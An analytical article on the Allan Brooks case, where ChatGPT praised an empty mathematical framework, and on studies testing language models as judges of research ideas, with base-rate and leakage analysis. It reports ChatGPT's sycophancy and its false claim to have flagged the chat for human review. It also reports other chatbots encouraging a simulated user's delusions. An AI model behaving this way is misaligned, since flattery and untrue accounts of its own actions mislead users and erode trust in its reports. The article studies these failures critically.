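The mathematical verdict came only afterwards. Terence Tao found the mathematics nonsensical, according to a summary of an episode of the *Atlantic* podcast Galaxy Brain in which the *Times* reporter Kashmir Hill discussed the case. The summary is second-hand and gives no reasons, but it fits the other accounts of the theory.

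Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, ended the episode, although it took two attempts. The first time, Brooks described his theories enthusiastically, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern Einstein if chronoarithmics were viable. Gemini hadn't said whether it was viable, but the reply briefly comforted Brooks, and ChatGPT agreed with the assessment.

On 24 May Brooks opened a new chat with Gemini and described the case as a hypothetical in which someone had created a framework that let ChatGPT solve knapsack problems with historic efficiency. He asked how likely it was that the framework was wrong. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks then spent half an hour passing each chatbot's replies to the other, until he no longer believed ChatGPT.

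Gemini's answer was right, but it was based on how rare such discoveries are and how often chatbots play along with their users, not on a mistake found in the theory. Brooks's second question may also have been leading, since asking for the odds that something is wrong invites doubt, just as his first description had invited praise.

Anyone who dismisses amateurs' work with chatbots because good results are rare will sometimes miss a good one. They would have missed Liam Price's proof of Erdős problem 1196, for example, which came from GPT-5.4 Pro. Specialists could distinguish Price's work from the rest because it included a proof they could follow.

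ChatGPT eventually apologized to Brooks and admitted that it had reinforced a false narrative. It also told him that it had reported the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no means of doing. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was so insistent on this that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether the feature existed. The confession was therefore no more reliable than the praise, and Brooks had good reason to believe it only because he had already checked elsewhere.

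### The knapsack claim and stringency

The knapsack problem is a good test of the framework because it is easy to state. Suppose a bag can hold 10 kilograms and there are three items to choose from.

| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 30 |
| B | 5 kg | 20 |
| C | 5 kg | 18 |

A does not fit with B or C, so the best choice is B and C, worth 38. With three items anyone can check every selection, but 50 items allow about 10¹⁵ selections. In 2025 nobody knew a method that was fast in every case.

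ChatGPT told Brooks that under his theory the weights and values could change over time, which would allow new solutions. Written as one of Kitcher's argument patterns, the claim would run roughly like this:

1. Some quantity Q, usually treated as fixed, changes over time.
2. Q changes in manner R.
3. So the problem about Q has solution S.

The pattern fails Kitcher's test of stringency because nothing restricts R. If A's weight may fall to 5 kilograms, A and B fit together and are worth 50. If B's value may instead rise to 40, B and C are worth 58. One can reach any total by choosing a suitable change, but no total reached this way answers the original question about the bag.

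Stating a rule could repair the pattern. Suppose A is a block of ice that loses half a kilogram a day without losing value. After two days it weighs 5 kilograms, and the best total really is 50. This derivation is strict, but it needs only the formula 6 − 0.5t for the weight after t days, and mathematicians have used functions to describe changing quantities for centuries. At least in this application, then, the framework is strict only where it relies on old mathematics, and its new part adds nothing.

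The same freedom explains how the framework could cover dolphins, consciousness and radio signals. All three involve change over time, and words such as "resonance" and "emergence", which Brooks and ChatGPT used often, can describe almost any change. Zeeman, by contrast, had to find a sudden jump before he could fit a cusp to it.

Brooks at one point mistyped the framework's name as "chromoarithmics", so that its first part referred to colour instead of time. Futurism reports that ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment. People overlook typing errors too, so this proves little, but it suggests a useful experiment. Someone could reverse the framework's central claim and ask a chatbot about that version in a fresh session. If the chatbot praises it just as warmly, the praise doesn't depend on the claim.

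The claim about encryption was much easier to test. If the 1,024-bit keys were common RSA keys, each depended on a number of about 309 digits that is the product of two primes. Breaking a key would mean finding those primes, and anyone could confirm them with one multiplication. As of 2025, no one had publicly factored an RSA number of that length. The factors of a published one would have persuaded the cryptographers Brooks wrote to, without their having to read about chronoarithmics.

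### Why the checks failed

ChatGPT proposed the applications, wrote the code for them and told Brooks what the results meant. Brooks ran the programs himself, sometimes for hours, but he had no training in computer science and could not tell what they were doing. A program can print "key cracked" without cracking a key. Lenat interpreted the output of the program AM, but he knew enough mathematics to recognize a prime number, so at least the proposals and the judgments came from different sources.

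ChatGPT also produced each new application in a single message. A mathematician who claims that a method works in another field usually has to spend weeks learning that field, and may find that the method fails there. A paragraph about dolphins contains no derivation, so it adds no conclusions to the count in Kitcher's measure.

Training also encourages chatbots to flatter and agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like". In April 2025 OpenAI made the problem worse with an update that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it. Brooks's conversation began about a week later, so withdrawing the update had not eliminated the problem. Also in April, OpenAI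 extended ChatGPT's memory of past chats, which let it use what Brooks had said about himself, such as that he always felt destined for something greater.

A model that can recognize flattery can still flatter users. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that ChatGPT could explain why encouraging such beliefs is wrong and still encourage them. Asking a model whether it is being sycophantic is therefore a poor check.

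Long conversations probably make the problem worse. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in longer chats, and Nolan reports Adler's suggestion that companies nudge users to start new ones. Paech, Klyman and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from delusional spirals and found signs of such degradation in how chatbots handled declarations of romance and claims that the chatbot was sentient. This finding may not extend to how chatbots assess theories, though it would be surprising if a model judged a result more strictly after praising it for two weeks.

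Brooks's second approach to Gemini avoided several of these problems by using a different model, a new conversation and more neutral wording. Because he changed all three together, the case does not show which mattered most.

### Other theories and newer models

Milton describes two other men in the support group that Brooks helped to start. In spring 2025, ChatGPT called one of them a visionary physicist for his new theory of the Big Bang. The other came to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics, and he spent five months working on it and a related software project. As with the cryptographer's puzzles, the useful check came from people who asked for the work itself. The programmers he hired saw that his files contained only meaningless pseudo-code.

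It is hard to say how common such theories are. By January 2026 the group had more than 200 members, but many had joined because of a relative, or because of beliefs that had nothing to do with science. Paech and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the user messages they studied. These came from conversations already known to have gone wrong, so the figure does not measure how common such thinking is among ordinary users. Someone can also have an empty theory without being deluded, and most people whose chatbot overpraises an idea presumably waste no more than an evening on it.

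Newer models seem to do better with users in distress. OpenAI says its work on GPT-5 with more than 170 mental health experts cut improper responses to such users by 65 to 80 per cent. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, a newer ChatGPT model and Claude tried to calm the simulated user, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions. Gemini's result is a reason to doubt that it is as reliable a judge as Brooks's story might suggest.

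The improvement is also uneven. In a study of GPT-5 reported by PsyPost, the odds of a less appropriate reply were about 26 times as high for psychotic prompts as for control prompts in the free version, and about 8 times as high in the paid version.

These tests measure how models respond to symptoms. Brooks was asking about circles out of curiosity and showed no symptoms when ChatGPT told him he had pierced the veil, so a system that monitors for distress would have detected nothing. A model could pass all of these tests and still tell a user without symptoms that an empty framework is profound.

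Masullo's draft on the generalized Riemann hypothesis provides better evidence about flawed mathematics. People using AI models found problems in it within hours, so by November 2026 models could find serious errors in long technical work when asked to look. But those people had not written the draft and were not hoping to hear that it was right.

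## Language models as judges of research ideas

ChatGPT's praise for Allan Brooks's theory was one system's judgement of one idea. Researchers have tested language models more broadly by having them judge thousands of hypotheses, proposals and papers, then comparing their judgements with scientists' opinions, experimental results or citations. None of these studies measured unifying power, so their relevance to frameworks depends on how closely the measures they used relate to it.

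### Agreement with scientists

The largest comparison with scientists' opinions is also one of the least favorable to the models. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and invited their authors to take part. For each preprint, 26 language models proposed hypotheses about the puzzle it addressed, without seeing the authors' own hypotheses. Each participant then rated five of the models' hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. In total, 5,259 scientists provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

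Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web, received the same instructions as the scientists. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on any question. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The main problem was that the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

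The models also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists had rated only the AI hypotheses, so no expert compared the novelty of the two groups. Still, this is a reason not to let one model judge a framework that another has proposed.

Asking a model to compare two hypotheses worked a little better than asking it for scores. The models agreed with the scientists' preferences 53 to 61 per cent of the time, but their choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. Training helped more. After Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on the scientists' ratings, its biology version picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated more novel in 69 per cent of pairs. They compare this with the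 61 per cent of cases in which two conference reviewers agreed on which of two submissions was better. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers judged papers instead of hypotheses and, unlike the model, had not been trained on thousands of ratings from the people whose judgements they were compared with.

The scientists' ratings are an imperfect standard too. When deciding what to pursue, they gave a hypothesis's probability more than twice as much weight as its novelty, and they favoured hypotheses that resembled their own work. They also knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, and highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue them, regardless of how they rated them. A model trained to imitate these preferences might well reject a framework for connecting a scientist's subject with an unfamiliar one.

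Bao and colleagues found that the models also rarely proposed that an expected effect is absent. Scientists did so in only 0.8 per cent of papers, but every model did so less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. A framework's stringency depends on what its pattern rules out, so a model that seldom considers absent effects may also overlook what a framework rules out, although the study did not test that.

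### Agreement with reviewers about novelty

*AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement, but its test was easier. The benchmark has 100 tasks, half of them calls for workshop papers and half open problems from surveys. An AI system must write a research proposal that fits a budget of four graphics processors, $200 of model use and eight weeks. The model Gemini 3.7 Flash then scores the proposal from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities, four of which are kinds of novelty.

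To check the novelty scores, Zhou and colleagues ran the judge on the titles and abstracts of 600 machine-learning papers and compared its scores with what reviewers had written. The judge came within one point of the reviewers on 94 to 97 per cent of papers for the novelty of the problem and of the method. But the reviewers' scores averaged about 3, and a judge that gave every paper a 3 would come within one point of every score except 1 and 5. The actual judge matched the reviewers' score exactly on only about half the papers.

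The reviewers had not scored these kinds of novelty. Gemini 3.7 Flash derived scores from their comments, so the same model produced both sets of scores being compared. If it tends to score "interesting" as a 3, for example, it will do so in both sets, and its scores will appear to agree with the reviewers' judgments.

Two of the four kinds of novelty are closer to what a framework offers. "Insight novelty" means a mechanism or boundary condition that changes how people understand a problem, and "scenario novelty" means a new domain that forces a redesign. The judge agreed with reviewers less on these two than on the others. For scenario novelty, it came within one point of the reviewers' scores on 81 per cent of the NeurIPS papers and 88 per cent of the ICLR papers. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with reviewers would not be measuring unifying power, since a theory can be new in all four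 ways and still only repackage known results.

### Scores before and after the work

Matching experts' first impressions of ideas is useful only if those impressions predict how the ideas turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this with ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Researchers had written 19 of the ideas and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24, and experts had scored them in an earlier study. They then assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and writing a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the results.

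| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas well above the human ideas at first, but slightly below them once the projects were finished. When each idea counts once, the final gap is not statistically significant, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had often assumed that the experiments would succeed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that some methods barely beat simple alternatives, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some AI ideas had also looked exciting because they included large studies with human raters, which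 the researchers then had to replace with automatic scoring. The AI ideas' scores still dropped more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those ideas out.

The experts' early scores were also poor at picking out the best ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, but this doesn't show that exciting ideas turn out worse, because with 24 ideas a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in size to be statistically significant. The study suggests that experts' early scores contained little information about the outcome, at least for this narrow kind of research.

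Testing a framework also takes much longer than a 103-hour project. These researchers found out whether an idea worked once, but people had to use Grassmann's product in several subjects over decades to find out whether it was general.

### Predicting which method wins

A model can learn from results directly instead of imitating experts. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that published papers had compared on the same benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the model's training data. The trained model, which could look up earlier papers, picked the better-performing method 77 per cent of the time.

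Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent. Wen and colleagues describe such models as no better than random guessing, which is too harsh given their scoring rule. They asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and marked the answer wrong if the model's choice changed. Guessing at random each time would therefore score only 25 per cent. The untrained models probably had some ability, though much less than the trained one.

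On 45 pairs from language research, the trained model got 29 right. Majority votes among groups of five experts got 22 right, which is about chance. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best expert on each topic, the experts got 27 right, so the model's lead depends heavily on which experts it is compared with. They also tested the model on 33 pairs built from unpublished projects, about half of them based on AI ideas, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes similar training for much smaller models, with results from public leaderboards.

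Wen and colleagues tested whether superficial features, such as length or the name of a famous laboratory, might sway their trained model, and had a language model suggest hundreds more. One suggested feature was a greater focus on new conceptual frameworks for learning and transferring knowledge. The trained model was right 81.6 per cent of the time when the winning method had more of this focus, and 61.2 per cent when it had less. So it seems to favour ideas that sound like frameworks, which would produce false positives if it were used to judge frameworks.

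The training target is also very different from unifying power, because a general method can easily do worse than other methods on a single problem. The von Mangoldt chains, for example, do worse than older methods on Behrend's bound. A judge trained only on that comparison would have learned to prefer the older methods.

### Learning from citations

Citations reflect use by many people over time, so they come closer to measuring generality than a single experiment does. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train a judge. From 2.1 million papers, they formed 720,341 pairs. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations than the other. The judge received the titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out its reasoning, and was rewarded for picking the more cited paper.

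Their best judge was right on 82.7 per cent of the test pairs, up from 69.7 per cent before training. It scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training pairs. A version trained only on computer science also improved slightly in mathematics, from 79.9 to 83.3 per cent. In one example, the judge correctly preferred a paper on an optimization algorithm to one on generating training data. It made a crude argument about generality, reasoning that such algorithms last while methods for producing data change quickly.

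However, the judge learns which papers people cite soon after publication. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over an unlimited future, but they have to use current counts, which they acknowledge can miss papers whose influence comes late. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers tend to pull ahead in citations only after several years, so a judge trained on early citations could learn to rate such papers lower.

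*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses publication records as the target instead. In management research, a model trained on decade-old publication decisions still beat newer general-purpose models and panels of experts. The result is impressive as prediction, and it also shows that what the field's journals reward had changed little in ten years, but it isn't evidence either way about whether they reward the right things.

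*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), a study of the ideas that models propose, also involves citations. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five language models in five set-ups. Each run started from five published papers. Some set-ups included a judge. In Co-Scientist, for instance, models rank competing hypotheses for novelty and significance in a tournament and then improve the winners.

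Tang and Yang compared the ideas with human papers in four ways:

- Ideas from the same area were more alike than human papers were, with an average distance of 0.554 against 0.599. Mathematics was the only one of twelve fields without this pattern.
- The ideas stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers that cited them, at 0.322 against 0.410.
- They covered 28.5 per cent of the following year's most common keywords, against 36.5 per cent for the later human papers.
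- The human papers most similar to the ideas had fewer citations than the later human papers did.

Software turns each text into a point in space, and the distances are measured between these points. Models that answered in one step stayed closest to the starting papers, at 0.265. Co-Scientist's ideas were farther away, at 0.328, but still closer than human work. Its more elaborate process, which includes a tournament, may have helped. Part of the gap between Co-Scientist and human work may come from how the comparison was set up. A human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited just one of the five starting papers, perhaps only for a technique, whereas the models had to build on all five.

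The last two measures would probably undervalue a new framework. In 1946 very few papers used the vocabulary of category theory, so the paper that introduced it would have covered hardly any of that year's common keywords. The citation measure takes the average for the 20 most similar human papers. A really new framework has no close neighbours, so that average describes papers about something else.

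### Convincing text as evidence

People used to need months or years to produce a well-written, wide-ranging theory, and many abandoned bad ones along the way. A language model can produce such a theory in minutes. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses Bayes's theorem to explain why the text itself is now weaker evidence that the theory is good.

Let T mean that a framework is general, and let C mean that it looks convincing. Then

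odds of T after seeing C = odds of T before × Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly C supports T. Most good frameworks can be made to look convincing, so the numerator is usually near 1. The ratio therefore depends mostly on the denominator, the chance that a bad framework looks convincing. Training rewards language models for text that people find plausible, which raises the denominator. When the denominator equals the numerator, the ratio is 1 and looking convincing is no evidence that a framework is good.

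Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from their brain activity. Suppose a picture looks realistic 95 per cent of the time when it reflects the brain signal, and 90 per cent of the time when it doesn't, because the software fills in the details. The ratio is then only 1.06, so a realistic picture is almost no evidence that the software is reading the signal. A stricter test is whether the picture can be used to pick out the right image from 100. If pictures that reflect the signal pass 90 per cent of the time and others pass 1 per cent of the time, the ratio is 90, and passing is strong evidence.

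People overestimate the evidence because they imagine that a convincing result would be an enormous coincidence if it were false. In another of the paper's examples, an observer sees a convincing output as one of a million possibilities, and so assumes it has a 1 in a million chance of appearing when the target is absent. The real chance is 1 in 50, so the observer overestimates the evidence by a factor of 20,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this excess, measured on a logarithmic scale, phantom evidence. If a true case has a 90 per cent chance of looking convincing, a single convincing output is 45 times as likely when the target is present as when it is absent. Showing only the best of several attempts weakens the evidence further. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one convincing fake rises to about 33 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 2.7.

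Rewriting a theory more clearly can't add evidence that it is general, and neither can review by a second model that reads only the text. A judge can get such evidence by trying to derive a new result with the framework, because the attempt can fail. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend tests that a fake can't easily pass, and give machine-checked proofs as the strongest kind. Such proofs rule out false theorems, but a framework that only restates correct results would also pass a proof checker like Lean.

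They also recommend negative controls, cases in which the target is known to be absent. Someone could write fifty wrappers, polish them as carefully as the real candidates, and count how many the judge passes. That count estimates the denominator of the fraction. Anyone who in practice picks the best of several frameworks should also pick the best of several controls.

### The base rate

The likelihood ratio has to be large enough to offset the rarity of general frameworks. The true share of proposed frameworks that are general is unknown and depends on who is proposing them, but it is surely small. Suppose it is 1 in 200. Out of 2,000 frameworks, 10 are then general and 1,990 are not. A judge that passes 80 per cent of the general ones passes 8 and misses 2.

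| Share of the others that the judge passes | General frameworks passed | Others passed | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 199 | 3.9% |
| 1% | 8 | about 20 | 29% |

Even the stricter judge is wrong about most of the frameworks it passes. At a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, catching all 10 general frameworks would raise the share of passes that are correct only from 3.9 to 4.8 per cent. Overall accuracy is misleading, because a judge that rejected all 2,000 frameworks would classify 99.5 per cent of them correctly, compared with 90 per cent for the judge in the first row.

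The first judge is still useful for deciding which frameworks to pursue. It narrows 2,000 to 207 and raises the chance that a given one is general from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 26. Those odds may justify a few days of a specialist's time on each, but they are too low to conclude that any particular one is general.

The judges' scores in the studies can't go straight into the table, because they come from pairs in which one member always wins, so half of the candidates are winners. One can convert the scores by assuming that a judge's ratings of general and other frameworks follow bell curves of equal width. A judge that is right on 77 per cent of pairs and passes 80 per cent of general frameworks would then pass about 42 per cent of the others, and only about 1 in 100 of the frameworks it passed would be general. A judge would have to be right on about 93 per cent of pairs to reach the first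 row of the table, and on nearly 99 per cent to reach the second. This conversion favours current judges, because their scores are for easier targets than generality.

Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If two judges like the one in the first row had independent errors, about 24 per cent of the frameworks that both passed would be general. If both passed the same empty frameworks, the second judge would add nothing. Language models learn from overlapping text and often share biases, such as the generous scoring that Bao and colleagues found, so their errors may be closer to identical than to independent.

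### Judging frameworks whose fate is known

Past frameworks can be used to measure a judge's false-alarm rate because their outcomes are known, but those outcomes are also in language models' training data. A model may rate Grassmann's extension theory highly because it was trained on linear algebra textbooks, and rate catastrophe theory poorly because it was trained on criticism of the theory. Suppose a model has memorised the outcomes of 90 per cent of the frameworks in a test and guesses the rest with a 50 per cent chance of being right. It would score 95 per cent on the test but only 50 per cent on new frameworks.

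The same problem affects tests that use citations. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) reports that models remember more about papers that people cite more often. This held even for recent papers that had almost no citations when the models were trained, probably because blogs and news reports had already discussed them. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent on Tong and colleagues' main test without special training, but the papers in that test dated from 2024 or earlier, so some of the score could come from memory. The gains that Tong and colleagues achieved by training models themselves are more reliable, because they persisted on papers published after the underlying models came out. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a reviewing model to predict long-term impact, acknowledges that its test does not strictly measure foresight, because its training data run through 2025 and its citation counts date from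 December of that year.

Removing the names from an old framework doesn't help much, since a model can recognize the exterior product under any name. Telling the model to ignore what happened later is also unreliable. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge came later.

Researchers often stop a model from looking up papers published after a cutoff date, but this doesn't remove what the model has already learned. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), researchers gave five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what the papers contained, and none of the models recognized any. The paper cautions that this test can't detect subtler memories, such as a half-remembered method. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods it might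 have read about with its forecasts for later ones. The model's success rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for the earlier periods, but the uncertainty interval ran from 5.3 points lower to 8.5 points higher, and the periods differed in other ways.

Leakage doesn't always matter. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research ideas with those in papers from 2026. Two models trained before any of those papers appeared produced ideas that matched the papers better than newer models' ideas did. But this may not hold for the frameworks whose outcomes we know best, because training data contains far more about them than about papers that had barely had time to become known.

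### Models trained only on old text

A cleaner solution is to train a model from scratch on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest such models, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on text published before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) puts the training text at 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. The developers used older software to read the scanned pages, because modern AI tools can insert present-day facts into old text.

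Later text can still leak into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests a model called TypewriterLM with questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 reveals a leak. A correct answer about an earlier event is harder to interpret, because the model might have learned it from a modern account that slipped into the training text. This second kind of leak is the more serious danger for a test of judgement, since a modern preface to an old book could reveal how the book's theory turned out.

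A less visible leak comes from the way models split text into pieces. They learn the splitting rules from a large collection of text, and words that are common in it tend to become single pieces. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that if the collection includes text from after the period being studied, terms that became important only later already get special treatment. Old concepts can then look more coherent and important than they did to people at the time.

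So far, trials with these models have come closest to the question in physics. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing talkie* that one aim of such work is to explore whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, a question raised by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A more modest test uses GPT-1900, a model trained on 22 billion tokens from before 1900. Its developers show it evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and it has to work out why the physics in its training data can't explain the result. The version described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* scored 0.58, and a later one did better.

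Even this test gives the model part of the answer, because the developers chose the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay knowing that these led to new physics. They also rewarded the model during training for reasoning about such contradictions, which gave it some of their hindsight. A physicist in 1900 had to pick those three puzzles out of many others, most of which turned out to have ordinary explanations.

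These trials also ask a model to explain evidence, not to judge how widely a framework will apply. One could test that judgment by asking talkie to rank category theory and catastrophe theory, which both appeared after its cutoff, among forgotten proposals from the same decades. This would resemble the test with adjoint functors suggested for scoring programs. But talkie is small by current standards and has read no mathematics from the years just before those frameworks appeared. If it rated category theory as empty, it might have failed to follow the definitions, as some of Grassmann's readers did.
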